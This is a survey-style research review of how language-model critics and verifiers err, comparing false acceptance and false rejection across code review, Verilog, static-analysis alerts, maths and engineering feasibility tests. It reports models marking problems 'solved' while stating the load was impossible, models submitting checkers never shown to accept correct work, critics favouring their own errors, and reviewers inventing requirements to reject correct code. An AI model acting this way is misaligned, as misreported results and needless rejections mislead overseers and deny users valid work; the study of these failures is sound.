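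The third remedy estimates the judges' error rates and corrects for them. For every pair of generator and judge, it applies Collot and colleagues' formula for the share of answers the judge will report as right. Fourteen generators and fourteen judges give 196 observed shares. The regression uses these to estimate 42 unknowns: a quality for each generator and two rates for each judge.

The observed shares alone don't show whether a generator that gets high marks is good or just has lenient judges. Without human labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. Jain and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the values known from labelled generators, and gave errors in TNR ten times the weight of errors in TPR. One labelled generator was enough to match the best vote, and with five the largest error fell to 1.2 points.

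The 1.2-point figure is an average of six single errors, because calibrating on five of the six generators leaves only one for testing. The veto's 2.8 is the worst of six, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The regression's advantage is probably real, since with four or more labelled generators it beat the best vote even for the least favourable choice of generators. But it corrects only the overall score, not individual verdicts, so it can't help a filter decide which comments to discard.

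The method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one generator to the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested that assumption on patches from 35 coding-agent submissions for 250 real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The projects' tests had established which patches worked. Three judges, which read the patches without running them, accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them, even after Li allowed for differences between tasks. Correcting a new agent's score with error rates measured on its predecessor raised the error in comparing the two from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The regression may have avoided this problem because its six labelled generators were fairly similar, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their comments valid.

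### Verdicts on whole programs

Critics that compare a whole program with a specification show no such consistent leniency. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models as judges of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. People wrote some of the functions and the same eight models wrote the rest, so the faults arose naturally. The judges saw a description and the function but could not run it. Test suites determined which functions were correct.

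GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. In Python it accepted only 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones, so it was stricter than in Java under the same instructions. Its discrimination was poor in both languages, with a d' of about 0.6 in Java and 0.3 in Python. When discrimination is this weak, a modest change in how often the critic accepts code determines whether its false acceptance rate or its false rejection rate is higher.

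The critics in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) are newer and much better, and most lean towards rejection. Mahmud collected 114 pairs of hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The modules in each pair share a specification, but one passes its tests in simulation and the other fails. In 97 pairs the bug is a real mistake by a code-writing model, and in the other 17 an engineer inserted it. Each of twelve reviewers saw one module at a time and could not simulate it.

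| Reviewer | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |

Eleven of the twelve critics missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, and together the twelve made 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances. Claude Haiku 5.5 is the exception to the pattern, but it made only two errors of one kind and four of the other, too few to show a lean in either direction. The result agrees with Jin and Chen's finding of high false-rejection rates on correct Python programs.

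Mahmud read the false rejections and found that reviewers often misapplied the rules of Verilog or invented requirements that weren't in the specification, such as a particular way of resetting the circuit. Some objected to legal features of a newer version of the language. The answer format also contributed to the weaker models' errors because it required the verdict before the reasoning.

A reviewer that flags most modules will catch most bugs even if it can't identify them, so Mahmud also checked the explanations. Overall, 94% of the true rejections identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, flagging 74% of the buggy modules but giving the right reason for only 41%. Only eight or nine of GPT-4.1's detections were based on false technical claims, so it usually found the bug, although it also rejected more than half of the correct modules.

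### Checkers that models write

In VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues had each model read a task, explore its environment, and write a program to check other agents' solutions. They didn't ask the models for verdicts, so the results measure how well the programs work. A model that writes a bad checker might still judge the same solutions well by reading them.

Each of the 222 tasks requires an agent to call software tools with the right arguments, change the state of an environment (for example, by cancelling a customer's booking) or repair code. Yin and colleagues ran each checker on hidden solutions, 4,993 in all, of which 31.4% were valid. The valid solutions include reworded and alternative versions of a reference solution, and the invalid ones include incomplete work, near misses and deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

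Nineteen models wrote checkers, and every model's checkers did worse on valid solutions than on invalid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions (TPR) and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones (TNR). A crash or missing verdict counted as an error on either kind of solution, so the error rates implied by these figures somewhat overstate both false rejection and false acceptance. The imbalance remains when only explicit verdicts count. For instance, DeepSeek V4 Pro's checkers rejected 21% of the valid solutions and accepted 10% of the invalid ones.

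The size of the gap depends on the kind of task. These are averages over the nineteen models:

| Task | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Changes of state | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code repairs | 40.2% | 90.6% |

On tool calls, eight of the nineteen models had a higher TPR than TNR.

In the records of nine models, checkers that rejected every solution to their task, valid or invalid, accounted for between 87.9% and 96.0% of all false rejections. GPT-6-astra, the top-ranked model, wrote 75 such checkers for the 222 tasks in one additional run. The published averages for that run imply that its other 147 checkers accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones, so false acceptance was the larger error among them. This comparison is slightly unfair because it excludes checkers that reject everything but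 would keep any that accept everything. The low TPR therefore comes more from the many checkers that reject everything than from a general tendency to be too strict.

A single mistaken condition can make a checker reject every valid solution. In one banking task, GPT-6-astra's checker had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless, read-only query. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the checker rejected them all. Another checker had to find three office items in a customer's order, but its keyword list didn't include headphones, so it also rejected all nine valid solutions.

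The models tested their checkers before submitting them, but the tests often missed these faults. Yin and colleagues traced the faults in 16 checkers to conditions the task didn't require. In eight cases, the model had tested its checker only on solutions that happened to meet the unnecessary condition. In the other eight, the model never got its checker to accept a correct solution but submitted the checker anyway.

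Model-written tests can also reject correct software patches. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turned real programming sessions into tasks and had a model write tests for each. On 30 tasks whose tests later needed revision, the original tests rejected 68.0% of one agent's correct patches and 80.9% of another's, frequently because they required details specific to the reference patch. Revising the tests reduced those rates by 34.0 and 32.0 percentage points but raised false acceptance by 16.2 and 17.5 points. GPT-6-astra judged which patches were correct, so its mistakes affect all of these figures.

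### Static-analysis alerts

A static analyser scans source code without running it and warns of possible flaws. Many of its alerts are false alarms, and a critic can help by deciding which are real. Here, dismissing a real alert is a false acceptance, because it passes faulty code, and upholding a false alarm is a false rejection.

In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-tier reasoning models (o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) on three suites of test programs (Juliet, FormAI and SV-COMP). On every suite, the models caught at least 98% of the real flaws, a false acceptance rate of 2% or less, and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false alarms, a false rejection rate of 5.2% or less.

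For the Juliet and SV-COMP figures, Klieber and colleagues ran the model several times and checked whether its verdicts agreed. For FormAI, they also had the model weigh the reasoning from each run before choosing a verdict. The Juliet result deserves less trust than the others because o4-mini could often recognize the published test cases, even after the researchers had disguised them. They therefore base their general claims mainly on FormAI, for which they used their own unpublished labels.

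Results on industrial code are consistent with this. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of alerts at the technology company Tencent, reports that methods combining a language model with static analysis removed 94–98% of false alarms while keeping most real ones.

A test set with few real flaws gives only a rough estimate of how many a tool misses. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) discusses earlier work in which about 84% of the Juliet alerts were real, compared with only 13 of 749 in another set. A tool caught all 13, but a tool that misses a fifth of real flaws would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same.

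### What explains the opposite results

The table gives the main differences between the studies. The rates for Yin and colleagues include missing verdicts.

| Study | Work judged | Origin of faults | Share wrong | Judged by running code? | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Comments on programs | Natural | 7.6% | No, but judges saw test results | Mostly under 4% | Mostly over 75% |
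| Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo | Java functions | Natural | – | No | 28% | 50% |
| Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo | Python functions | Natural | – | No | 54% | 35% |
| Mahmud | Verilog modules | Mostly natural | 50% | No | 2–59% | 0–26% |
| Yin and colleagues | Agents' solutions | Constructed | 68.6% | Often | 30–79% | 4–21% |
| Klieber and colleagues | Alerts | Mixed | – | No | Up to 5.2% | Up to 2% |

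The choice of critic can't explain the contrast between the feedback and Verilog results, because both studies tested GPT-4.1. It rejected 59% of correct Verilog modules and accepted 2% of buggy ones. On the students' programs, every judge rejected at most 16.2% of the valid comments and accepted at least 46.5% of the invalid ones, so GPT-4.1 must have accepted invalid comments at a much higher rate than it rejected valid ones.

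The difference more likely comes from the work being judged. A comment usually makes one claim, so a critic has little to object to, while a program has many lines and an objection to any one of them is enough to reject it. GPT-5 showed the same pattern in Hard2Verify, where it was more lenient on single steps than on whole proofs. The standards also differed. The human experts accepted comments that were merely redundant, which left few grounds for a false rejection, whereas the Verilog reviewers had to interpret the specification themselves and were sometimes too strict. However, critics aren't always strict with whole programs, since GPT-4-turbo was lenient on Java functions.

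Mahmud compared natural and injected bugs directly, using 42 designs for which both kinds were available. The twelve reviewers together missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 injected ones (1.8%). An injected bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own mistake sits in code that looks plausible throughout, so studies that rely on injected bugs probably understate false acceptance. But this four-point difference is far too small to explain the gap between 2% and 75%, and the faults in the comments and in most of the Verilog modules were natural anyway.

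The base rate isn't part of either error rate, and a critic that sees one item at a time can't observe it directly. But it does make the measurements more sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the experts had wrongly failed 1% of the valid comments on students' programs, those roughly 55 comments would make up 12% of the comments labelled invalid, and judges that accepted them would look more lenient than they were.

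Labelling mistakes inflated the number of false acceptances in the Verilog results. Mahmud found that six "buggy" modules out of an original 120 were correct and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Before he removed them, those six accounted for half of the apparent false acceptances. Tests can also be too weak. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) selected 30 patches that had passed both a standard and a strengthened test suite, then found that three of them failed on inputs that no test had tried. A critic that flagged those three would have been right, but scoring it by the tests alone would have counted three false rejections.

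Running code doesn't determine which error is larger either. The critics that only read code erred in both directions, and VerifierBench's checkers, which often ran it, mostly rejected valid work. A program that runs a solution must still compare the result with some requirement, and it will reject valid work if its author got that requirement wrong. Execution gives stronger evidence when it demonstrates a specific fault. Klieber and colleagues had a model write programs to trigger the flaws that alerts described, and a validity check rejected every trigger aimed at a false alarm. A trigger that passed the check was strong evidence of a real flaw, although failing to find a trigger wouldn't prove that the code was safe.

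*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system that checks alerts about possible flaws in code without running the code. A language model prepares a small program around the suspect code, and a conventional analyser then tries to prove that the reported error can't occur. The system dismisses an alert only if the proof succeeds and the small program passes a separate check. Otherwise it keeps the alert, accepting more false alarms to lower the risk of dismissing a real flaw.

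Alerts may also be easier to judge than the other kinds of work. An alert specifies a location in the code and a type of flaw, so the critic doesn't have to search the whole program for an error or guess what the author was supposed to build. That could explain why fairly modest models had low rates of both errors, though nobody has tested the same critics on the same code with and without the alert.

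## Experiments that vary the solution, its author and the critic

Comparing benchmarks can't explain why critics lean toward false acceptance or false rejection, because the problems, the solutions' authors, the labels and the critics all change at once. A few experiments hold most of these fixed and vary the rest. The broadest is the 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, whose filtering test appeared at the start of this report. They used GPT-4o and fourteen open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and critic. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level exam questions and 901 problems in logic, reading and graduate-level science. Zhou and colleagues drew eight of each generator's 64 attempts at a problem, four right and four wrong where possible, and had the critics judge them.

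### Problem difficulty

Zhou and colleagues divide the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, which they measure by the average success rate of the fifteen generators. As problems get easier, critics accept a steadily larger share of correct solutions, but the share of incorrect solutions they reject (TNR) shows no clear trend. Both results hold across model families and all three subject areas.

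The mix of generators also changes between the groups, because weak generators rarely solve the hardest problems and strong ones rarely fail the easiest. Most correct solutions to hard problems therefore come from strong generators, and critics accept correct solutions from strong generators slightly more often. This should raise TPR on hard problems, but TPR is lower there, so the mix can't explain the drop. Zhou and colleagues also tested six pairs of generator and critic separately, and in every pair TPR rose as the problems got easier.

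The flat TNR is harder to interpret because weak generators write most of the wrong solutions to easy problems, and critics catch weak generators' errors more often. TNR should therefore rise as problems get easier, even if difficulty itself makes no difference. If it stays flat, that rise could be offset by critics catching fewer of the same generator's errors on easier problems.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that TPR changes in this way because critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On harder problems, the critic's own answer is more likely to be wrong, which leads it to reject correct solutions that disagree with it. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the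 same contents. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o, as the critic, also counted two of Bob's six possible draws as favourable, but gave 1/5 as the answer and rejected the solution.

Their other example is less convincing. Given that platypuses are mammals, the generator had to say whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out an animal being both. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that answer in favour of "no", which is correct if you also use the fact that mammals aren't reptiles.

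Hand-picked examples show that critics sometimes work this way, but not how often. Better evidence is that the critics' balanced accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing, on the hardest multiple-choice reasoning problems. Suppose a question has three options, and the critic always chooses a wrong one and accepts only solutions that choose the same option. It rejects every correct solution, so its TPR is 0. A wrong solution picks one of the two wrong options, and the critic disagrees with it about half the time, so its TNR is 50% and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, the same critic would reject eight out of nine wrong solutions and score 44%. With open-ended answers, it would score close to 50%.

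Scores fell below 50% only in the subject area with three- and four-option questions, as expected under this account. But faulty answer keys could produce a similar pattern, because a question with a wrong key looks hard when difficulty is measured by disagreement with the key.

Scoring critics by final answers probably also exaggerates the effect of problem difficulty. ProcessBench showed that solutions with correct final answers contain faulty steps far more often on hard problems than on easy ones, so in some of the extra "false rejections" on hard problems, the critic is probably right to object to the reasoning.

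An appendix reports the same test with two critics that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Their TPR follows the same pattern, but their TNR also rises in all three areas as problems get easier. Part of that rise may occur because weak generators produce a larger share of the errors on easy problems. But the ordinary critics judged a similar mix and their TNR did not rise, so longer reasoning probably helps critics find errors in easier problems.

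### Generator strength

Zhou and colleagues measured TNR only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, and TPR only on problems that every generator had solved at least once. For each problem, they drew one wrong solution from each generator for TNR or one correct solution for TPR, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Each critic therefore judged every generator on the same problems for a given rate, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain differences between generators.

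The share of correct solutions that the critics accepted (TPR) was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators. The share of wrong solutions they rejected (TNR) fell steeply as the generators got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the critics, including the two reasoning models, showed the same trend in all three areas.

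Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a strong generator makes a mistake early and then reasons consistently from it, while a weak one contradicts itself. Their example is a question about the probability that two people get an even sum when each picks one of the first six primes at random. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then also counted the case that gives an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction and worked out the correct answer, 13/18. GPT-4o's solution left out the case where both people pick 2, but was otherwise consistent. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it and left out the same case in its own explanation.

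The example also shows that critics don't always solve the problem for themselves. Qwen2.5-72B could find the right answer, and would have rejected both solutions if it had compared them with that answer. But a single pair of solutions is weak evidence for a general claim about coherence. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the claim directly by writing the same mistake in both a coherent and an incoherent form.

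The experiment shows that changing the author changes a critic's TNR on the same problems, but it doesn't isolate which property of the author matters. Stronger models may also write longer or better organized solutions, and the most striking comparison also changes the family relationship between author and critic, because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer.

Wrong answer keys could also contribute. Requiring every generator to fail at least once retains any problem with a wrong key, and a strong model's "wrong" answer to such a problem may well be right. But this can explain only a small part of the drop. If a tenth of the retained problems had wrong keys, they could account for at most about ten of the 51 points by which Qwen2.5-72B's TNR fell.

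It is less clear whether the critics were worse at distinguishing strong generators' errors from correct work, or more willing to accept anything a strong generator wrote. A fall in TNR from 68% to 17% lowers d' by 1.4, while a much smaller rise in TPR, from 90% to 99%, raises it by 1.0. If both happened together, d' would fall by only 0.4 while c rose by 1.2, so most of the change would be a shift toward leniency. Zhou and colleagues don't report d', and the published rates can't show which explanation is right because they measured TPR and TNR on different sets of problems.

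Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small comparison of stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged steps written by all three, and all of them found errors more easily in the steps by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the other two models' steps.

### Shared errors and model families

A critic may have particular trouble catching errors it would have made itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares how models judge their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family and solutions from other families. The main comparison uses 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families on nine sets of tasks, ranging from Sudoku to factual questions.

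Models that are better at solving the tasks have a higher false acceptance rate on solutions from themselves and their own family, but a slightly lower one on solutions from other families. Lu and colleagues present these results as trend lines rather than a table of rates. They conclude that critics are biased toward solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

Generator strength could explain part of this pattern without any such bias. A strong model judging itself has to catch a strong generator's errors, while its average over other families includes models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, whose errors are presumably much easier to catch. The families also overlap, because the four DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. This overlap probably reduces the measured difference between families.

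Lu and colleagues' similarity test partly addresses this. For pairs of different models, they measured how similar the solutions were by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more often the model acting as critic accepted the other's wrong answers, both within model families (24 pairs) and across them (108 pairs).

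They then repeated the analysis, measuring similarity by the log-probability per token that the critic assigned to the generator's text, minus that generator's average across all critics. False acceptance again rose with similarity, with a slope of 0.238 within families and 0.459 across them. Across families, a log-probability 0.1 higher goes with a false acceptance rate about 4.6 percentage points higher. Subtracting each generator's average largely stops differences in generator strength from producing this result. Differences between critics could still produce it, since a critic that assigns a high log-probability to every text may also accept almost everything.

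A fully crossed experiment can account for both how lenient each critic is and how easily each generator's errors pass. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then had every model judge the wrong answers from all six, with the authorship hidden. They estimate both factors with a statistical model and attribute any remaining difference when the critic and generator are the same model to the critic judging its own errors.

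All six critics were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors by other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A critic that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% of its own at the low end of that range and 90% at the high end. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average, and false acceptance was a larger error than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

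Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the old one or was compatible with it. A critic that solves the problem and compares answers will therefore tend to accept its own errors when it repeats them, and to reject its own correct work when its second attempt is wrong. This would explain how comparing answers causes false rejections in Zhou and colleagues' study and false acceptances here. These were short answers about images, so the result may be weaker for long solutions in which the critic can find a specific faulty step.

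A critic might also be lenient because it knows that a solution is its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separates this from shared ignorance by placing the same error either in the model's own answer or in outside text. Most models corrected the error much less often in their own answer, and the gap averaged 64.5%. But the models were continuing an answer rather than judging a finished one. Lu and colleagues' prompt attributed every solution to a student, so knowledge of authorship is unlikely to explain their results.

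A critic can also falsely reject fewer correct steps when the steps are its own. In Pandit and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more often, though its rates varied less between authors. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly everything, regardless of which model wrote it.

These results fit Li's finding with coding agents that error rates measured on one generator can mislead when applied to another. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives each error its own probability of passing the critic instead of assuming a single rate. Some errors pass almost every time, particularly those that the generator tends to make and the critic tends to miss. The paper recommends measuring the whole range of these probabilities on the generator's own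 mistakes, not on artificial mistakes or another model's.

### The critic's ability, size and training

Better problem solvers generally make better critics, but the benefit depends on how hard the problem is. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, balanced accuracy on hard problems stopped improving at about 65% once a critic could solve 10% to 20% of the problems in the whole set. On problems of medium difficulty, it rose steadily with the critic's solving ability, and on easy ones, it rose faster once the critic could solve about 90%. However, *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks.

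Higher balanced accuracy doesn't show which type of error has become less common. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as critics of Qwen2.5-72B's solutions to reasoning problems. Both rejected fewer than half of the wrong solutions, but Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had slightly higher balanced accuracy only because it accepted more of the correct solutions. Qwen2.5-7B was less lenient even though it belongs to the same family as the generator, so family alone doesn't predict which critic will accept more wrong solutions.

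Lu and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they compared models of different sizes. Larger critics were more accurate and consistently rejected fewer correct solutions, but their false acceptance rates often rose. For example, larger DeepSeek models accepted more of the wrong solutions from their own family. The models were ready-made, so they can differ in training as well as size. When a critic judges its own solutions, changing the critic also changes the solutions.

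Lu and colleagues kept model size fixed by comparing Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant or reasoner. Post-training raised average problem-solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When the models judged their own solutions, post-training made them reject fewer correct ones but accept more wrong ones. Post-trained Qwen3 also accepted more wrong solutions from its own family, while both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 became considerably more useful as critics of other families.

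Self-acceptance may have risen because post-training changed the solutions, rather than because it made the critics more lenient toward the same errors. A better solver makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are likely to be harder to detect. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have the versions from before and after post-training each judge both versions' errors, then compare the four false acceptance rates.

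Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving, so the errors left in their final answers are ones that checking didn't catch. To test this, they searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The two families that used such phrases most often also benefited least from judging their work again, as the explanation predicts. However, with only four families, other differences in training could produce the same pattern, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

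The type of task also matters. Relative to how well models could solve the tasks, critics did best on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and worse on factual questions and matrix multiplication. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers, without solving the puzzle. A critic usually has to know an obscure fact to check it, so it often can't judge answers to questions it lacks the knowledge to answer itself.

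### Flaw size

None of these experiments measures how large an error is, because mistakes in a proof or a medical answer have no common scale. Engineering limits provide such a scale. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (October 2026), Yang and Wang gave models problems about steel beams under load and spinning turbine disks. Some problems specified a load beyond the beam's collapse point or a speed beyond the disk's bursting point, so one or more of the requested quantities didn't exist. The models had to mark each answer "solved" or "cannot solve".

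The models were judging whether a problem was possible, not whether someone else's solution was correct, but the errors are comparable. Marking an impossible problem as solved corresponds to a false acceptance, and declining a possible one corresponds to a false rejection.

If the limit is c and the stated load or speed is d, the size of the flaw is

m = d/c − 1

so a load 10% above the collapse load has an m of 10%. Two independent methods of calculation confirmed each limit. The flaws ranged from 0.01% to 30%, and the possible problems fell short of their limits by similar amounts. Yang and Wang summarize the results with a curve borrowed from research on perception:

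P(reject a flaw of size m) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · Φ((log₁₀ m − log₁₀ μ) / s)

P(reject a possible problem) = γ

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The false rejection rate, γ, is the lowest point on the rejection curve. The midpoint, μ, is the flaw size at which rejection is halfway between its lowest and highest rates, and a larger s makes the rise more gradual. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of flaws the model would miss however large they were. For example, if μ is 1%, s is 0.5, and γ and λ are zero, the model rejects 2% of flaws of size 0.1%, 50% of those of size 1% and 98% of those of size 10%. Raising λ to 0.2 would cap the rejection rate at 80%.

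The curve distinguishes two kinds of failure. A model that can't calculate precisely enough has a high μ and catches large flaws but not small ones. A model with a high λ misses flaws for some reason unrelated to their size.

The data often couldn't determine these values. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 flawed solutions in the main and fine-grained tests, with flaws as small as 0.01%, so their midpoints could be anywhere below that. Opus 4.8 rejected none of the 20 impossible beams in the main test, which fits either a lapse rate near 100% or a midpoint beyond the largest flaw. Fable 5.1 showed the clearest transition: in one set of beams, it rejected none of the six with a 0.03% flaw and all six with a 0.1% flaw. But it missed larger flaws in other sets, so 0.1% wasn't a reliable threshold. Yang and Wang base their conclusions on the raw counts.

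| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Possible problems rejected | Limits calculated precisely enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15/20 | 17/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2/20 | 17/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Opus 5 | 1/20 | 9/18 | 0/38 | 10/10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0/20 | 5/18 | 0/38 | 9/10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19/20 | 10/18 | 18/38 | 8/10 |

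The last column comes from separate questions that asked only for the limit. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could calculate it well, but they missed nearly all the impossible beams, including some loaded 10% or 30% beyond collapse. The largest median error of any model in calculating a limit was 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% flaw. Poor calculation therefore can't explain the large misses. (Six of Gemini's misses, five of them on beams, were calls that returned no answer.)

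The three models accepted 74 impossible problems in the main test. Of those 74 replies, 27 described the load or speed as beyond the limit, or gave a limit below it, but still reported "solved". All 27 came from Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. Another 29 gave answers that matched an altered version of the problem, such as a beam with a stronger section at the middle support. The remaining 18 showed no sign of a check against the limit.

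Ambiguity in the original text explains why Opus 5 accepted some of the altered beams. The text didn't say which of two beam sections determines the strength at the middle support, and 14 of the 20 impossible beams become possible if the stronger one does. Yang and Wang added the standard rule, which uses the weaker section, and a statement that the data were exact. Opus 5 then rejected 5 of the 20 beams, up from none. Of the 15 responses that still accepted a beam, 13 included an acknowledgement that the load was impossible.

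Yang and Wang then tested new designs with the clearer wording and asked some models only whether the load or speed was achievable. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 impossible beams it received, and neither rejected a possible design. When asked for full answers on the same designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible ones and Gemini accepted 6 of the 20, even though the instructions said to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value.

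This is good evidence that the form of the request caused many of the failures, since the designs and models were the same. A false acceptance therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognize the flaw. An ordinary critic's task is closer to the feasibility question, because a critic judges a solution instead of producing one. The high acceptance rates for full answers may thus overstate how often these models would accept the same flaws when acting as critics.

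GPT-6-Luna, by contrast, rejected too many valid designs. In the main test it rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams but also 15 of the 20 possible ones, so it showed little ability to tell them apart. When asked only whether new disks could reach the stated speed, it rejected 14 of 20 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. Separating the judgment from the calculation thus reduced false acceptances for Opus 5 and false rejections for GPT-6-Luna.

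## How instructions, output format and earlier context shift the balance

In the steel-beam tests, a model's errors depended on whether the question asked for a full calculation or only a judgment of feasibility. Error rates for critics of finished solutions can also change by tens of percentage points when the prompt asks for a different kind of reply or sets a different standard, and by smaller amounts when the conversation contains an earlier review.

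### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen found the largest of these effects in code review when they asked five models whether short Python programs met a written description. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of programming exercises, and from QuixBugs, a set of algorithms with known defects. Each of the more than 700 tasks had one correct program and one buggy one, and the models could not run either.

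One of the three prompts asked only for a yes or no, and another asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. Each cell in the table shows the false rejection rate and then the false acceptance rate on HumanEval, in percent.

| Critic | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
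|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 / 2 | 59 / 0 | 73 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 / 2 | 34 / 1 | 36 / 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 / 9 | 23 / 7 | 34 / 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 / 17 | 87 / 7 | 84 / 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36 / 7 | 31 / 15 | 49 / 5 |

On MBPP, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 184 of about 513 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 451 with the longest. Its false acceptances fell from 19 to nearly zero, so it rejected at least 14 more correct programs for each additional incorrect one it caught.

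Even without the extra requests, false rejection was the larger error. Its rate was higher in 42 of the 45 combinations of critic, benchmark and prompt, with two ties and one exception (Mistral on QuixBugs, when asked for an explanation). Some of this gap may come from the test material. The HumanEval bugs were injected, and injected bugs tend to be easier to catch than natural ones. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that a short description can allow several valid programs, so a critic that interprets the description differently may reject the official program.

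For some critics, the longest prompt mainly moved the criterion. Gemini's rates on HumanEval give a d' of about 2.0 with both the shortest and the longest prompt, but its c falls from −0.36 to −0.59, so it became stricter without getting better at telling correct programs from buggy ones. GPT-4o's d' is harder to compare because its false acceptance rate on HumanEval was exactly zero with the longer prompts.

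Asking for an explanation and asking for a fix had different effects. The explanation alone made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter but hardly affected Gemini. It made Mistral more lenient, lowering its false rejection rate on all three benchmarks and doubling its false acceptance rate on HumanEval. The request for a fix had a more regular effect. Compared with the explanation prompt, the longest prompt raised false rejection on every benchmark for every critic except Llama, whose rate fell on all three. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the longest prompt asks for an explanation only after a "no".)

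Jin and Chen suggest that the longer prompts lead models to audit the code more deeply. But all three prompts ask for the verdict first, so a model that answers in that order decides after reading the request for an explanation and a fix but before writing either. A simpler possibility is that asking what is wrong and how to fix it implies that something is wrong. Jin and Chen also allow that the longer prompts may signal a different standard of review.

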